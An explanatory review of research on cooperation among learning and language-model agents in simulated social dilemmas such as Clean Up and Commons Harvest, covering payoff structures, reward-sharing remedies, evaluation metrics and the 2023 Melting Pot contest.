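# How far cooperation in simulated public goods and harvest games transfers to real situations

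## What are public goods and harvest games, and what would it mean for their results to transfer?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, but all do worse if nobody cooperates. For example, every farmer on an irrigation canal benefits when the channels are clear, but each would rather leave the digging to the others. Economists and psychologists have long studied such situations in laboratory games played for small sums of money. In recent years, AI researchers have placed artificial agents in simulated worlds with the same conflict of interests to find out whether and under what conditions they cooperate.

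Much of this work uses public goods games and harvest games. In a public goods game, players give up some of their own payoff to create a benefit that everyone shares. In a harvest game, players draw on a common-pool resource, a stock that is open to anyone and that shrinks or collapses if they take too much too fast. Free riding means taking the shared benefit without contributing to it. Transfer is the degree to which a result from such a game holds with other partners, under other rules, or in deployment, where an agent's actions affect real people or organisations.

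### The linear public goods game

The simplest version has no map and no movement. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave each of n players an endowment of y tokens. All players decide at the same moment how many tokens to put into a common project. Player i contributes gᵢ, keeps the rest, and earns

πᵢ = y − gᵢ + a(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ), where 0 < a < 1 < na.

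The marginal per capita return, a, is the amount each group member, including the contributor, receives for each token contributed. Since a is below 1, a player gets back less than one token for each token contributed, whatever the others do. A player who cares only about money therefore contributes nothing. But the group's total return per token, na, is above 1, so the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

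Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, ran the game with four players and 20 tokens each, multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally. Each player's share of a contributed token was thus 1.6 / 4, which makes a = 0.4. If every player either contributes all 20 tokens or keeps them all, the formula gives these payoffs:

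| Number who contribute | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A player always earns 12 more by keeping their tokens than by contributing them. Free riding earns 44 instead of 32 if everyone else contributes, and 20 instead of 8 if no one else does. Each switch to free riding also lowers the group's total by 12. Human players drift toward free riding, as expected from these payoffs. In the last of ten rounds, between 53 and 75 percent of Fehr and Gächter's subjects contributed nothing when they could not punish one another.

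The prediction does not depend on the size of the group. Subjects in *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* played in groups of 10 or 100 with a = 0.3. In a group of 100, a contributed token was worth 30 tokens to the group but still only 0.3 to the contributor.

The incentive to contribute nothing depends on the benefit rising in a straight line with contributions. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* also covers a threshold game, in which every player receives a fixed reward if contributions reach a set level and nothing from the project otherwise. If the reward is large enough, selfish players can have reason to contribute even in a single round, because a player who withholds a contribution may lose the reward along with everyone else. The remaining disagreement is over how much each player should contribute. Clean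 Up, the best-known simulated public goods game, also has a threshold.

### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

In the token game, cooperation is a single choice. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, objected that real dilemmas play out over time, that people can cooperate to different degrees, and that each party acts on partial information while watching what the others have started to do. They studied dilemmas in small grid worlds instead, where an agent needs a series of moves to cooperate.

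*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules of Clean Up and Commons Harvest in Melting Pot, a suite of more than 50 games that DeepMind researchers built. In both games, an agent sees only an 11-by-11 window of cells, which extends nine rows ahead of it, one row behind, and five columns to each side. On each step it can move forward or backward, sidestep, turn, or fire a beam at another player. It gets 1 point of reward for each apple it collects.

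Clean Up has seven players, an orchard and a river. Pollution enters the river at a constant rate. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and past a certain level of pollution they stop growing. Players have an extra action that removes a little pollution, but it reaches only a short distance in front of them, so a cleaner must leave the orchard and work at the river while the others eat. Cleaning carries no direct penalty in this version, but the cleaner misses out on apples it could have picked. A hit from the beam takes a player out of the game for 50 steps.

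Agapiou and colleagues put no number on the pollution threshold. In the original game, by Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, new waste appears with probability 0.5 on each step until it covers 40 percent of the river, at which point growth is zero. Each game starts in that state, so nobody eats until somebody cleans. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of several such games, let the river stay clean for the first 50 steps. Apple growth in their version is at its maximum while pollution stays under a lower threshold, falls in a straight line as pollution rises, and reaches zero at an upper threshold. (The paper's labels for the two thresholds are the wrong way round; as printed, apples would grow best beside a filthy river.)

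In Commons Harvest, apples grow in patches. At each step after an apple is picked, the probability that it grows back depends on how many other apples remain within two cells. The waiting times below follow from the Melting Pot probabilities if the number of neighbouring apples stays the same.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step, Agapiou and colleagues | Average wait | Chance per step, Hughes and colleagues |
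|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.025 | 40 steps | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 200 steps | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0 | never | 0 |

Once the agents have eaten every apple in an isolated patch, no more grow there for the rest of the game. An agent alone on the map has no reason to take the last apple until near the end, but an agent among others does, because another agent may eat the apple it leaves. Agents therefore cooperate by leaving apples uneaten. Melting Pot also has a closed variant, where the apples grow in rooms with one entrance that a single agent can guard, and a partnership variant, where each room needs two guards.

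Results reported for the same game can come from versions with noticeably different rules. In the first harvest game for learning agents, from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents could fire a beam that removed its target for 25 steps. In the version Hughes and colleagues used, the target instead lost 50 points and the agent that fired lost 1. Clean Up varies too. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) used a ten-agent version in which an agent loses a point each time it uses the cleaning beam, whereas in Melting Pot's version it loses only time.

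The agents differ as well. A reinforcement learning agent starts by moving at random and learns the rules only by trial, adjusting a neural network as it receives rewards. In the method Leibo and colleagues used, the network estimates how much reward will follow from each possible move. The agent takes the move with the highest estimate, except for a share of moves it makes at random to keep exploring.

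A language-model agent is a large language model that reads a text description of the situation and writes its next action, which software then carries out in the game. It has often had no practice at the game, so its choices depend on what it learned from its training text and on how the description is worded.

Gallego's set-up differs from both patterns. A language model writes a program that controls all ten agents, then revises it based on the scores. Gallego points out that this removes the conflict between individual and group, since one program assigns every agent's duties. High scores are therefore evidence of good scheduling, but very weak evidence about what separate, self-interested parties would do.

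### When a simulated world counts as a dilemma

The token game's payoff formula makes the conflict easy to see. A grid world allows too many possible courses of behaviour for anyone to write such a formula. Researchers instead pick some policies, which are rules that turn what an agent has observed into its next move. They label some of these policies cooperative and others defecting, then measure what each earns in groups that mix the two. If the payoffs satisfy certain inequalities, the game is a sequential social dilemma, in which cooperation is a course of behaviour over many moves.

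Leibo and colleagues stated the inequalities for two players, and Hughes and colleagues extended them to N. Let C(k) be the average payoff to a player who cooperates when k of the others cooperate, and D(k) the payoff to a player who defects in the same company. Then:

1. C(N − 1) > D(0). Everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect.
2. C(N − 1) > C(0). Cooperating among cooperators beats cooperating alone.
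3. At least one of two temptations exists. Under *fear*, D(k) > C(k) when few others cooperate, so a player defects to avoid exploitation. Under *greed*, D(k) > C(k) when many others cooperate, so a player defects to exploit them.

A graph of C and D against k is called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. For the token game with four players, C(k) = 8 + 8k and D(k) = 20 + 8k. D is 12 higher than C at every k, so both fear and greed are present.

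The grid worlds look different. Guo and colleagues measured the curves over 30 games, using agents trained on a shared reward as cooperators and agents trained only on their own reward as defectors. Clean Up showed greed, because apples grew only if at least three agents cleaned, but once enough of them did, an agent earned more reward by staying in the orchard. Commons Harvest showed fear, because an agent did best by holding back if everyone else did, but in the open version a single defector could severely cut the others' returns. Trustworthy assurance that the others will cooperate would therefore help a lot in Commons Harvest, while in Clean Up it makes free riding attractive.

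Agents have much to gain from cooperating in both games. In Clean Up, Guo and colleagues' agents ended with a mean return of 0 when rewards were purely individual and 970 when all of them received one common reward. In the open version of Commons Harvest, the figures were 67 and 420.

These diagnoses depend on both the game and the policies chosen for it. Hughes and colleagues created defectors in Clean Up by disabling some agents' cleaning action, and cooperators in Harvest by stopping some agents from picking where apples were sparse. A more skilful cooperator, such as one that drove defectors away from the last apple, could change the shape of the curves. Cooperativeness also comes in degrees, so researchers have to choose a cut-off between cooperators and defectors.

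The diagnosis also doesn't settle how agents will behave. Leibo and colleagues studied one game in which two agents compete for apples and can zap each other, and another in which two agents hunt prey together. Both games reduced to a prisoner's dilemma, in which fear and greed are both reasons to defect. Yet they found one factor that encouraged cooperation in the apple game and discouraged it in the hunt, and another that did the reverse. Someone who knew only the payoff table would have predicted the same response to each factor in both games.

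### What researchers measure

An agent's return, Rᵢ, is the total reward it collects in one game. Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can describe a group whose interests partly conflict, and they proposed four. For N agents and a game of T steps:

- Efficiency, or collective return, is the sum of all returns divided by T.
- Equality is E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ). It equals 1 when all agents earn the same and falls as the gaps widen.
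- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A low value means that they took what they could early and the stock gave out.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, as opposed to sitting out after a hit from the beam.

Each measure can mislead by itself. In the token game, equality is 1 when all four players contribute and also when none does, but about 0.87 when there is a lone free rider. One of the comparison methods in Gallego's experiments sometimes produced a group in which every agent cleaned and nobody ate, with perfect equality and an efficiency of −2.87. High returns can also mislead. At one stage of training, Perolat and colleagues saw efficiency and sustainability rise while peace declined. The agents were knocking one another out of the game, and the apples survived mainly because fewer agents were left to pick them, rather than because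 the agents showed restraint. Guo and colleagues counted the apples left on the map as a sign of cooperation in Commons Harvest, and found that the count also stays high when agents are so altruistic that they hardly pick any.

Melting Pot's main score is narrower than any of these. It is the mean return of the agents being tested, called focal agents, and excludes the returns of the unfamiliar background agents placed among them. In one Clean Up scenario, the focal agents join a group of altruists who clean constantly, and they score best by eating and never cleaning. Agents that score well there have adapted well to the group by free riding.

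### Three kinds of transfer

Suppose a group of agents keeps the river clean and shares the apples fairly. Whether that result holds elsewhere depends on what changes.

In *transfer to new partners*, the rules stay the same but the co-players change. Success in self-play, where every player is a copy of the same agent, does not show that an agent can cooperate with new partners, because agents that have only played with each other can adapt to each other's habits. A division of labour that worked among them may fail when a new partner does not take the expected role. Melting Pot was designed to test this kind of transfer.

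*Transfer to new rules* involves a change in the map, the payoffs, the available actions or the kind of dilemma. Melting Pot's tests with strangers do not measure it, because the agents have already had unlimited practice in the same world. For many learning agents, part of the obstacle is technical. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, note that a policy trained in one game cannot be used in another, since what agents observe and what they can do may differ. For example, Clean Up agents have a cleaning action that has no use in Commons Harvest. Cooperation also requires effort in Clean Up but restraint in Commons Harvest, so practice at one may not help with the other. A language-model agent can at least read new rules and act under them, but its choices may not follow the new incentives.

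*Transfer to deployment* is the kind that matters outside the laboratory. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car manufacturer that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival fleets or will soon make up most of the traffic. The proportion may also shift from day to day. The cars have to deal well with strangers, some of them human, and their way of driving has to be tolerable if every car adopts it.

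An agent that coped with new partners and new rules in simulation would still have been tested in worlds where a designer fixed the rewards and knew which behaviour to count as cooperative. Apples are easy to count, but on a road the designer has to decide what to reward, and the score may not include the people harmed by a bad choice. Melting Pot's main score similarly omits the background agents. Agapiou and colleagues suggest measuring those agents' returns as an indication of how trained agents might affect humans. This would detect some of the harm to others if the background agents respond roughly as people would.

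Failure to cooperate in these games may not transfer to real situations either. Perolat and colleagues observe that human communities often successfully manage fisheries and pastures that standard theory predicts they will ruin. The players in these games cannot sign contracts, complain to a regulator or vote on a new rule, and agents that strip a simulated orchard might behave acceptably with such institutions in place.

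## What made learning agents cooperate inside the simulations?

Learning agents that receive only their own reward usually strip the orchard in Commons Harvest and neglect the river in Clean Up. Researchers have overcome both failures, mostly by changing the reward each agent learns from. These changes depend on things a simulator supplies automatically, such as a running record of what every other agent has earned.

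### How self-interested learners fail

Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent with an orchard to itself learned to harvest sustainably. But agents in groups spent roughly the first 900 games wandering about, eating the apples they came across and slowly learning to head for the densest patches. They soon stopped firing their beams because it gained them nothing. They then became so good at harvesting that they emptied the orchard about halfway through each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

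After about 1,500 games the harvest began to recover, and it eventually rose slightly above its starting level. During this stage the agents kept knocking one another out of the game, at first when apples were scarce and gradually when they were plentiful too. With the beam disabled, agents learned much less sustainable behaviour. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire the beam. That agent took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested there sustainably.

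The selfish learners that Hughes and colleagues trained failed in both games, which the researchers attributed to two problems. One is collective action, since no agent can save the orchard by itself. The other is credit assignment over time. Picking an apple brings an immediate reward, but the lost regrowth shows up many steps later, which makes it hard for a trial-and-error learner to connect the two.

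Difficulty with credit assignment can prevent cooperation even where interests barely conflict. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained five agents in a game with several kinds of mushroom. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to whoever eats it, and a green one gives a reward of 2, split among everybody. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones. Agents trained in the full group from the start ate almost only red mushrooms. They did not learn to eat green ones unless the researchers began with one player and gradually added the others. A group's failure to cooperate may therefore come from a learning problem rather than a real social dilemma.

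### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues borrowed a model from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. Each agent learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − (α / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is the agent's own reward at the current step and eᵢ is a running total of its rewards in which older ones fade. Agents eat at different moments, so without the running total an agent would fall "behind" whenever somebody else happened to bite first. The weight α sets the penalty for earning less than others, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy. β sets the penalty for earning more, which they liken to guilt.

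Guilt increased cooperation in Clean Up. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned steadily and the group earned far more than groups of selfish learners did. A guilty agent that is ahead can close the gap fastest by cleaning, because that grows apples for the others. Envy had no such effect, since fining a free rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, envy worked better than guilt. Envious agents fined the agents that were eating fastest, just as those agents were overharvesting, and one envious agent in a group of five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. But the group lost a large part of its gains to the fines.

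Guilt has to be widespread to work, and the token game shows why. Take the version with four players and 20 tokens each, and leave envy out. If the other three contribute, a free rider earns 44 and they earn 24 each, so the free rider's guilt costs 20β. Contributing earns 32 with no gap, so it is the better choice once β is above 0.6. If one of the others is a committed free rider, β has to be above 0.9. With two free riders it has to be above 1.8, which means that the player minds a gap of one token more than the loss of one. Hughes and colleagues likewise found that guilty agents were easy to exploit and succeeded only when they made up a large proportion of the group. (The weights themselves do not carry over to the grid worlds, where α = 5 and β = 0.05 gave the strongest results. A gap in the running totals brings a new penalty at every step, so a small β adds up.)

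The penalties also had to be prompt. When Hughes and colleagues delayed them, the benefit disappeared. This suggests that inequity aversion helped partly by attaching an immediate penalty to behaviour that would do its damage much later. An agent that could already foresee that damage would presumably benefit less from inequity aversion.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, had less success with inequity aversion in two-player games. They proposed a different formula, which combines the future returns of both agents:

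u = (wRᵢ^ρ + (1 − w)Rⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here w is the weight an agent puts on its own return. If ρ = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and lower values of ρ make lopsided outcomes worth less. The researchers set w to 0.3, so each agent counted the other's return more than twice as heavily as its own. Their results, in total reward per step, were:

| Agents | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
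| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Rewarded for the group's average | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 0.72 |

Both agents cleaned in nine out of ten Clean Up runs with the combined formula, whereas selfish pairs always ended up with one cleaner and one free rider. The Clean Up figure for inequity aversion is very rough because its standard deviation across runs was 0.60. The Harvest figures come from a single random seed.

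### Sharing the reward

A more direct remedy is to make the agents trade part of their earnings. In the scheme Willis and colleagues studied, each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others:

Rᵢ′ = sRᵢ + ((1 − s) / (n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

The agents are selfish at s = 1, while at s = 1/n they split the group's total reward equally, which amounts to a common team reward.

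How much do the agents have to share? In the linear token game, the answer follows from the marginal per capita return, a. A player who contributes one more token changes their own earnings by a − 1 and those of each other player by a. After the exchange, the player's net gain is

s(a − 1) + ((1 − s) / (n − 1)) × (n − 1)a = a − s.

A player therefore earns more by contributing if s is below a, and the same either way if the two are equal. At a = 0.4, a player must give away at least 60 percent of their earnings for contributing to match or beat free riding. For example, suppose that three players contribute everything and the fourth decides whether to join them. If the fourth contributes, all four earn 32, so the exchange changes nothing, whatever the value of s. If the fourth free rides, they earn 44 before the exchange. They end up with 34 if they keep half of that, 32 if they keep 40 percent,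 and 30 if they keep 30 percent.

Willis and colleagues call this threshold the self-interest level, s\*. It is the largest share that agents can keep while every agent still prefers to cooperate, whatever the others do. In their public goods example, as in the derivation above, players contribute when the share they keep, s, is below the marginal per capita return, k/n, where k is the number by which the game multiplies contributions.

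A grid world has no such formula, so the researchers estimated s\* by training. They first trained selfish agents in groups that grew from one to seven players. Then they lowered s in steps and kept training the agents at each step, to see when the group would stop acting selfishly. They took s\* to be the largest share at which the group's total was not statistically worse than the best they measured. In Commons Harvest the estimate was between 0.29 and 0.33, so agents had to give away roughly 70 percent of their apples. In Clean Up it was between 0.25 and 0.29, so they had to give away nearly 75 percent.

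In Commons Harvest, the mean total reward rose abruptly, from 295 when agents kept a third of their reward to 540 when they kept 29 percent. In Clean Up, three selfish agents would clean at the start of a game, leave as soon as apples appeared and return only when growth had stopped. After training with reward exchange, one of them cleaned full time, picked no apples and received its reward from its share of what the others earned.

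Starting from selfish habits makes the test demanding. Agents that had only played alone also learned to cooperate at a value of s slightly above the measured range, though more slowly. In both games, agents trained at s\* did better than agents trained with a full team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that a team reward makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its moves helped, and lets agents that do little benefit from the work of others.

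Guo and colleagues ran the same scheme in their own versions of the games. They expressed each level of sharing as the ratio of what an agent gains from another agent's apple to what it gains from its own. The second column converts this ratio into the share each agent keeps in a group of seven.

| Value of another's apple relative to one's own | Share kept, if n = 7 | Return in Clean Up | Return in Commons Harvest (open) |
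|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 1,260 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1,780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 18% | 1,310 | 393 |
| 1 | 14% | 970 | 420 |

Guo and colleagues' Clean Up results fit those of Willis and colleagues well, including the drop when agents share everything, but their Commons Harvest results do not. Willis and colleagues' agents had recovered fully by the time they kept 29 percent, whereas Guo and colleagues' agents did best with a common reward. The maps and training procedures differed, so a self-interest level seems to be specific to one version of a game and one way of learning it, and a designer could not safely assume it holds for another version.

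Guo and colleagues also tested social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people prefer to divide rewards between themselves and others. Each agent gets its own reward minus a penalty of w × |θ\* − θ|. The angle θ is the arctangent of the ratio of the others' average reward to the agent's own. The target angle θ\* is 0 degrees for keeping all the reward, 45 for an equal split and 90 for giving it all to the others. In Clean Up, returns were about 0 with a target of 0 degrees, 51 at 45 degrees and 1,411 at 90 degrees. In open Commons Harvest, agents with an equal-split target earned slightly less than selfish ones, probably because a group can split its rewards equally and still ruin the orchard.

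All of these formulas add or compare the rewards of different agents, so they need a common unit. The games have one because an apple is worth 1 to every agent. Reward exchange also needs a binding agreement made in advance, and whether anyone could impose one outside a simulation is a separate question.

### Group size

In the derivation for the token game, a larger group makes cooperation harder only if it dilutes the contributor's own benefit. If the multiplier k stays at 1.6, then a = 1.6/n, and players can keep at most 40 percent in a group of four, 16 percent in a group of ten and 1.6 percent in a group of 100. If a stays the same, as when each extra member enjoys the full benefit of a clean river, the threshold does not change.

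Commons Harvest has this kind of dilution because the agent that picks an apple gets all of it, while the whole group bears the loss of regrowth. Before Willis and colleagues introduced any sharing, groups of two to four selfish agents kept the orchard in good condition in all five training runs. With five to seven agents, the harvest collapsed. The researchers attribute the collapse to each agent's share of the future loss becoming so small that overharvesting was tempting. However, each new agent also put more pressure on the same orchard, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

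In Clean Up, by contrast, returns rose steadily as groups grew to seven players. But the researchers had scaled apple growth and pollution to group size, partly because a single agent cannot keep up with pollution at the normal rate. Bigger groups therefore had more apples to eat and could earn more even if they cleaned too little.

The break between four and five players is not a general limit, because two selfish agents were enough to leave hardly any apples by the end of a game in Wei and colleagues' version of Harvest. Sharing rewards also doesn't recover everything that a larger group loses. Even after reward exchange, Willis and colleagues' seven agents together collected less than one agent did alone. All seven would have been better off if one had harvested while the other six waited in a corner and took their share of the reward.

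### Cooperation without seeing others' rewards

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, object that an agent's reward is a private signal that others can rarely see outside a simulator. In their method, each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies this model to the other agents' experiences, in effect asking what it would have earned in their place. The estimate for agent j is

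r̂ᵢⱼ = fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ′)

where fᵢ is agent i's model, oⱼ and oⱼ′ are agent j's observations before and after its move, and aⱼ is the move. Running totals of these estimates replace the true rewards in formulas such as inequity aversion. In one version, the agent adds the resulting social term to its reward. In another it leaves its reward alone and changes how strongly it reinforces each of its moves, so that a move counts for more if things then went better than expected for the others.

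In Clean Up with five agents, selfish learners rarely cleaned, while agents using the estimates produced about as much as agents that saw the true rewards. The division of labour differed considerably:

- The most productive group saw the true rewards, and each agent valued the average reward of the others. It collected 1,530 apples, but its two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing.
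- Inequity-averse agents using estimates collected about 12 percent less. Each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

This second group also outperformed inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards. Judged by true rewards alone, an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. Agents that saw the true rewards and faced a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating altogether. The estimating agents avoided this because their totals included a forecast of what each agent would earn from its current position.

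Commons Harvest was harder. The best estimating agents doubled the selfish learners' return and ate their apples four times later on average. Agents that saw the true rewards and valued others' gains earned even more, but almost all of the extra went to one agent. Inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards almost stopped harvesting or fined one another, which brought their mean collective return down to −1,935.

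The method removes one requirement on the simulator but adds others. During training, each agent receives every other agent's observations and actions, and in the main experiments it could see the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues narrowed the view to a 15-by-15 window, the inequity aversion version failed because its forecasts were wrong for positions the agent had seen only in part. The version that changes how moves are reinforced still worked, although its effect weakens in larger groups, where each agent has less influence on the average outcome. The estimates match the true rewards only if all agents value the same things. In one test, two of the five agents valued each apple at 2. The agents still cooperated, but no method gave those two more or fewer apples because of the value they placed on them.

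### Optimising the whole group at once

Joint optimisation goes furthest because it replaces the agents' separate interests with a single score for the group. This can be limited to training. Guo and colleagues tested a centralised method in which agents act separately, but during training a single network receives all their observations and evaluates their actions. The method did well in Clean Up but trained less stably, and in the partnership version of Commons Harvest its agents earned less than agents that simply shared a common reward. Hughes and colleagues add that agents trained on a group reward adapt too closely to their particular co-players, and that the designer may not have access to everyone's rewards.

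The most thorough form is a single program for all the agents. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), a language model revised such a program for Clean Up three times. Its best programs reached an efficiency of 1.79 when it was given only the average reward after each attempt, and 2.75 when it was also given measures such as equality and sustainability. A low average can result from either too few cleaners or too many, and the extra measures show which. A simple learning algorithm scored −0.16, but it was a weak baseline that failed to learn when to clean.

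In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego let a second AI agent rewrite the instructions, feedback and helper code used by the first model. Efficiency rose from 1.93 to 3.20 with one language model and from 0.86 to 3.12 with another. How individual agents fared depended on which score the system was built to maximise. With the model that reached 3.20, maximising the total left the worst-off agent with a return of −211, because the programs made some agents clean permanently, and they lost one point each time. Maximising the worst-off agent's return raised it to 290 and lowered efficiency only to 3.16. The programs did this mostly by rotating cleaning duty according to each agent's number and the clock, and they could use the entire state of the game to do so.

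The remedies need the following from whoever runs the simulation:

| Remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Every agent's rewards in a common unit; enough guilty agents, or a way for envious ones to fine others |
| Altruism, fairness or a target split | Every agent's rewards in a common unit |
| Reward exchange | Transferable rewards and a binding agreement on the share |
| Estimated rewards | Every agent's observations and actions during training; similar values across agents |
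| Common reward or central training | One trainer with access to all agents' rewards or observations |
| One program for all agents | Control of every agent and a full view of the world |

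## Does cooperation survive when the other players are strangers?

The agents that learned to clean the river or avoid overharvesting the orchard had trained together, so each had adapted to the others' habits. Two public contests tested how well agents cooperate with partners they have never met. The 2023 contest used four Melting Pot games, and the 2024 contest used language-model agents in worlds described in text. In both contests, most entries did not clearly beat a baseline the organisers already had. Either the agents lacked the skill to cooperate with strangers, or the scoring rewarded something other than cooperation.

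### How Melting Pot creates strangers

A Melting Pot test, called a scenario, combines a world with a set of background agents. Researchers first train their focal agents in that world, by any method and for as long as they like. They then place some of the focal agents among background agents those agents have never encountered. The focal agents can react to what the strangers do, but they get no further training.

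In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority. In one such Clean Up scenario, a few free riders join the group, which tests whether it keeps cooperating. In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority and have to fit in with an unfamiliar group, such as one whose members take turns cleaning.

The researchers who train the agents don't know how many a scenario will include, and each seat for a trained agent is filled by an independent draw. This makes a fixed division of labour risky. If two of seven trained agents specialise in cleaning and the other five only eat, a scenario with three seats for trained agents has a (5/7)³, or 36 percent, chance of including no cleaner. Leibo and colleagues, who built the first version of Melting Pot, added another test in which every player is a copy of one agent. In a game about chemical reactions, some agents did well with their training partners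 but badly among their own copies, because each had learned one job and relied on others to do the rest.

The background agents are mostly learning agents too. Designers reward them for particular events, such as cleaning the river, and then link the resulting behaviours with short scripts. One Clean Up bot, for example, cleans only when other players are cleaning. Researchers still use these bots as unfamiliar partners, as in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026). But each bot follows a pattern that a designer planned, so the bots are a limited sample of the strangers an agent might meet.

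### What the score leaves out

For a scenario with N players, m of them focal, the score is the average return of the focal agents:

R̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

Here cᵢ is 1 if player i is a focal agent and 0 if it is a background agent, and E[Rᵢ] is the player's expected return over the draws of agents and the chance events in the game. An entry's overall score is the average of R̄ over a distribution of scenarios.

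*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' report on the 2023 contest, calls this overall score cooperative intelligence. The organisers define that as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, meaning the sum of all players' returns. The formula measures only how well an agent achieves its own goals. To account for social welfare, the organisers chose scenarios where an agent could achieve its goals and promote welfare at the same time. But an agent could also score well in those scenarios without promoting anyone else's welfare.

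Suppose two focal agents and one background agent each hold territory worth 100 points, and the score is 100. If the focal agents remove the background agent and split its land, they earn 150 each and the score rises to 150, while the background agent's return falls to 0. The total is 300 in both cases, so even a score based on total welfare would not reflect the harm. Only the background agent's return or a measure of equality would show it.

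Agapiou and colleagues chose the focal average because they wanted one measure for the whole suite, and the total return is always zero in purely competitive games, where one player's gain is another's loss. That reason did not apply to the contest, since all four of its worlds have mixed motives.

Returns also differ greatly between worlds, so researchers rescale them. Agapiou and colleagues gave the worst agent a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. The agents included one that moves at random and an "exploiter" trained on the test scenario itself. Rescaling this way can make poor agents look good. In a game called Coins, the random agent's return was so far below zero that every trained agent got a high score, although none had learned to cooperate. In one Clean Up scenario, the exploiter did no better than the random agent.

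Shared rewards produced much of the cooperation among agents that trained together, but they also look less useful in tests with strangers. Leibo and colleagues trained three kinds of learning agent, each in a selfish version and a version that shared rewards. On average, the sharing versions scored lower with strangers than the selfish ones did. In two coordination games, two of the three kinds did about as well in self-play whether or not they shared rewards, but with strangers the sharing versions' scores fell much closer to those of random play. The sharing versions had never met a defector in training and were easy to exploit.

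The pattern varied by game. In Clean Up, only agents that shared rewards did significantly better than random. When Agapiou and colleagues later retuned the agents and added many scenarios, the versions that shared rewards came out ahead in one of the two coordination games where they had done badly before. Agents that shared rewards were also usually better partners. In Leibo and colleagues' tests, background agents earned more on average alongside them, which a ranking by focal return doesn't measure.

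### The 2023 Melting Pot contest

The contest used four worlds:

| World | Players | Conflict of interests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | Cleaning the river makes apples grow for everyone, but cleaners miss out on eating |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Berries ripen up to three times as fast if all are one colour, but players prefer different colours and would rather eat than plant |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Players collect tokens for cooperating or defecting, which determine their payoffs when they meet |
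| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Players earn rewards from walls they have coloured, and can break into other rooms and remove their owners |

In the development phase, 73 teams submitted agents for 22 public scenarios. The organisers then created 51 held-out scenarios and kept their background agents secret. Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation, in which each selected entry played 80 games per scenario. Eight of them scored above the best baseline that Agapiou and colleagues had published.

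The players in the held-out scenarios were less unfamiliar than the term "held-out" suggests. For ten days before the final, teams could submit agents to 12 of the 51 scenarios, see their scores and make changes. The held-out scenarios also varied the same features as the public ones, such as the number of visitors and the type of reciprocating bot. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that the two sets were probably more alike than they had expected.

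The winning entry, from a team called Marlshmallows, used hand-written rules instead of learning. The team wrote a separate set for each world and refined them by watching the agents play. In Clean Up, its agents walk to the west wall and stand side by side. On step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the rest go to eat. A cleaner leaves the river if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps or has seen enough other players in the water. It returns when it runs out of apples. These rules let the agents coordinate without fixed roles, but they also let them stop cleaning whenever strangers will do it.

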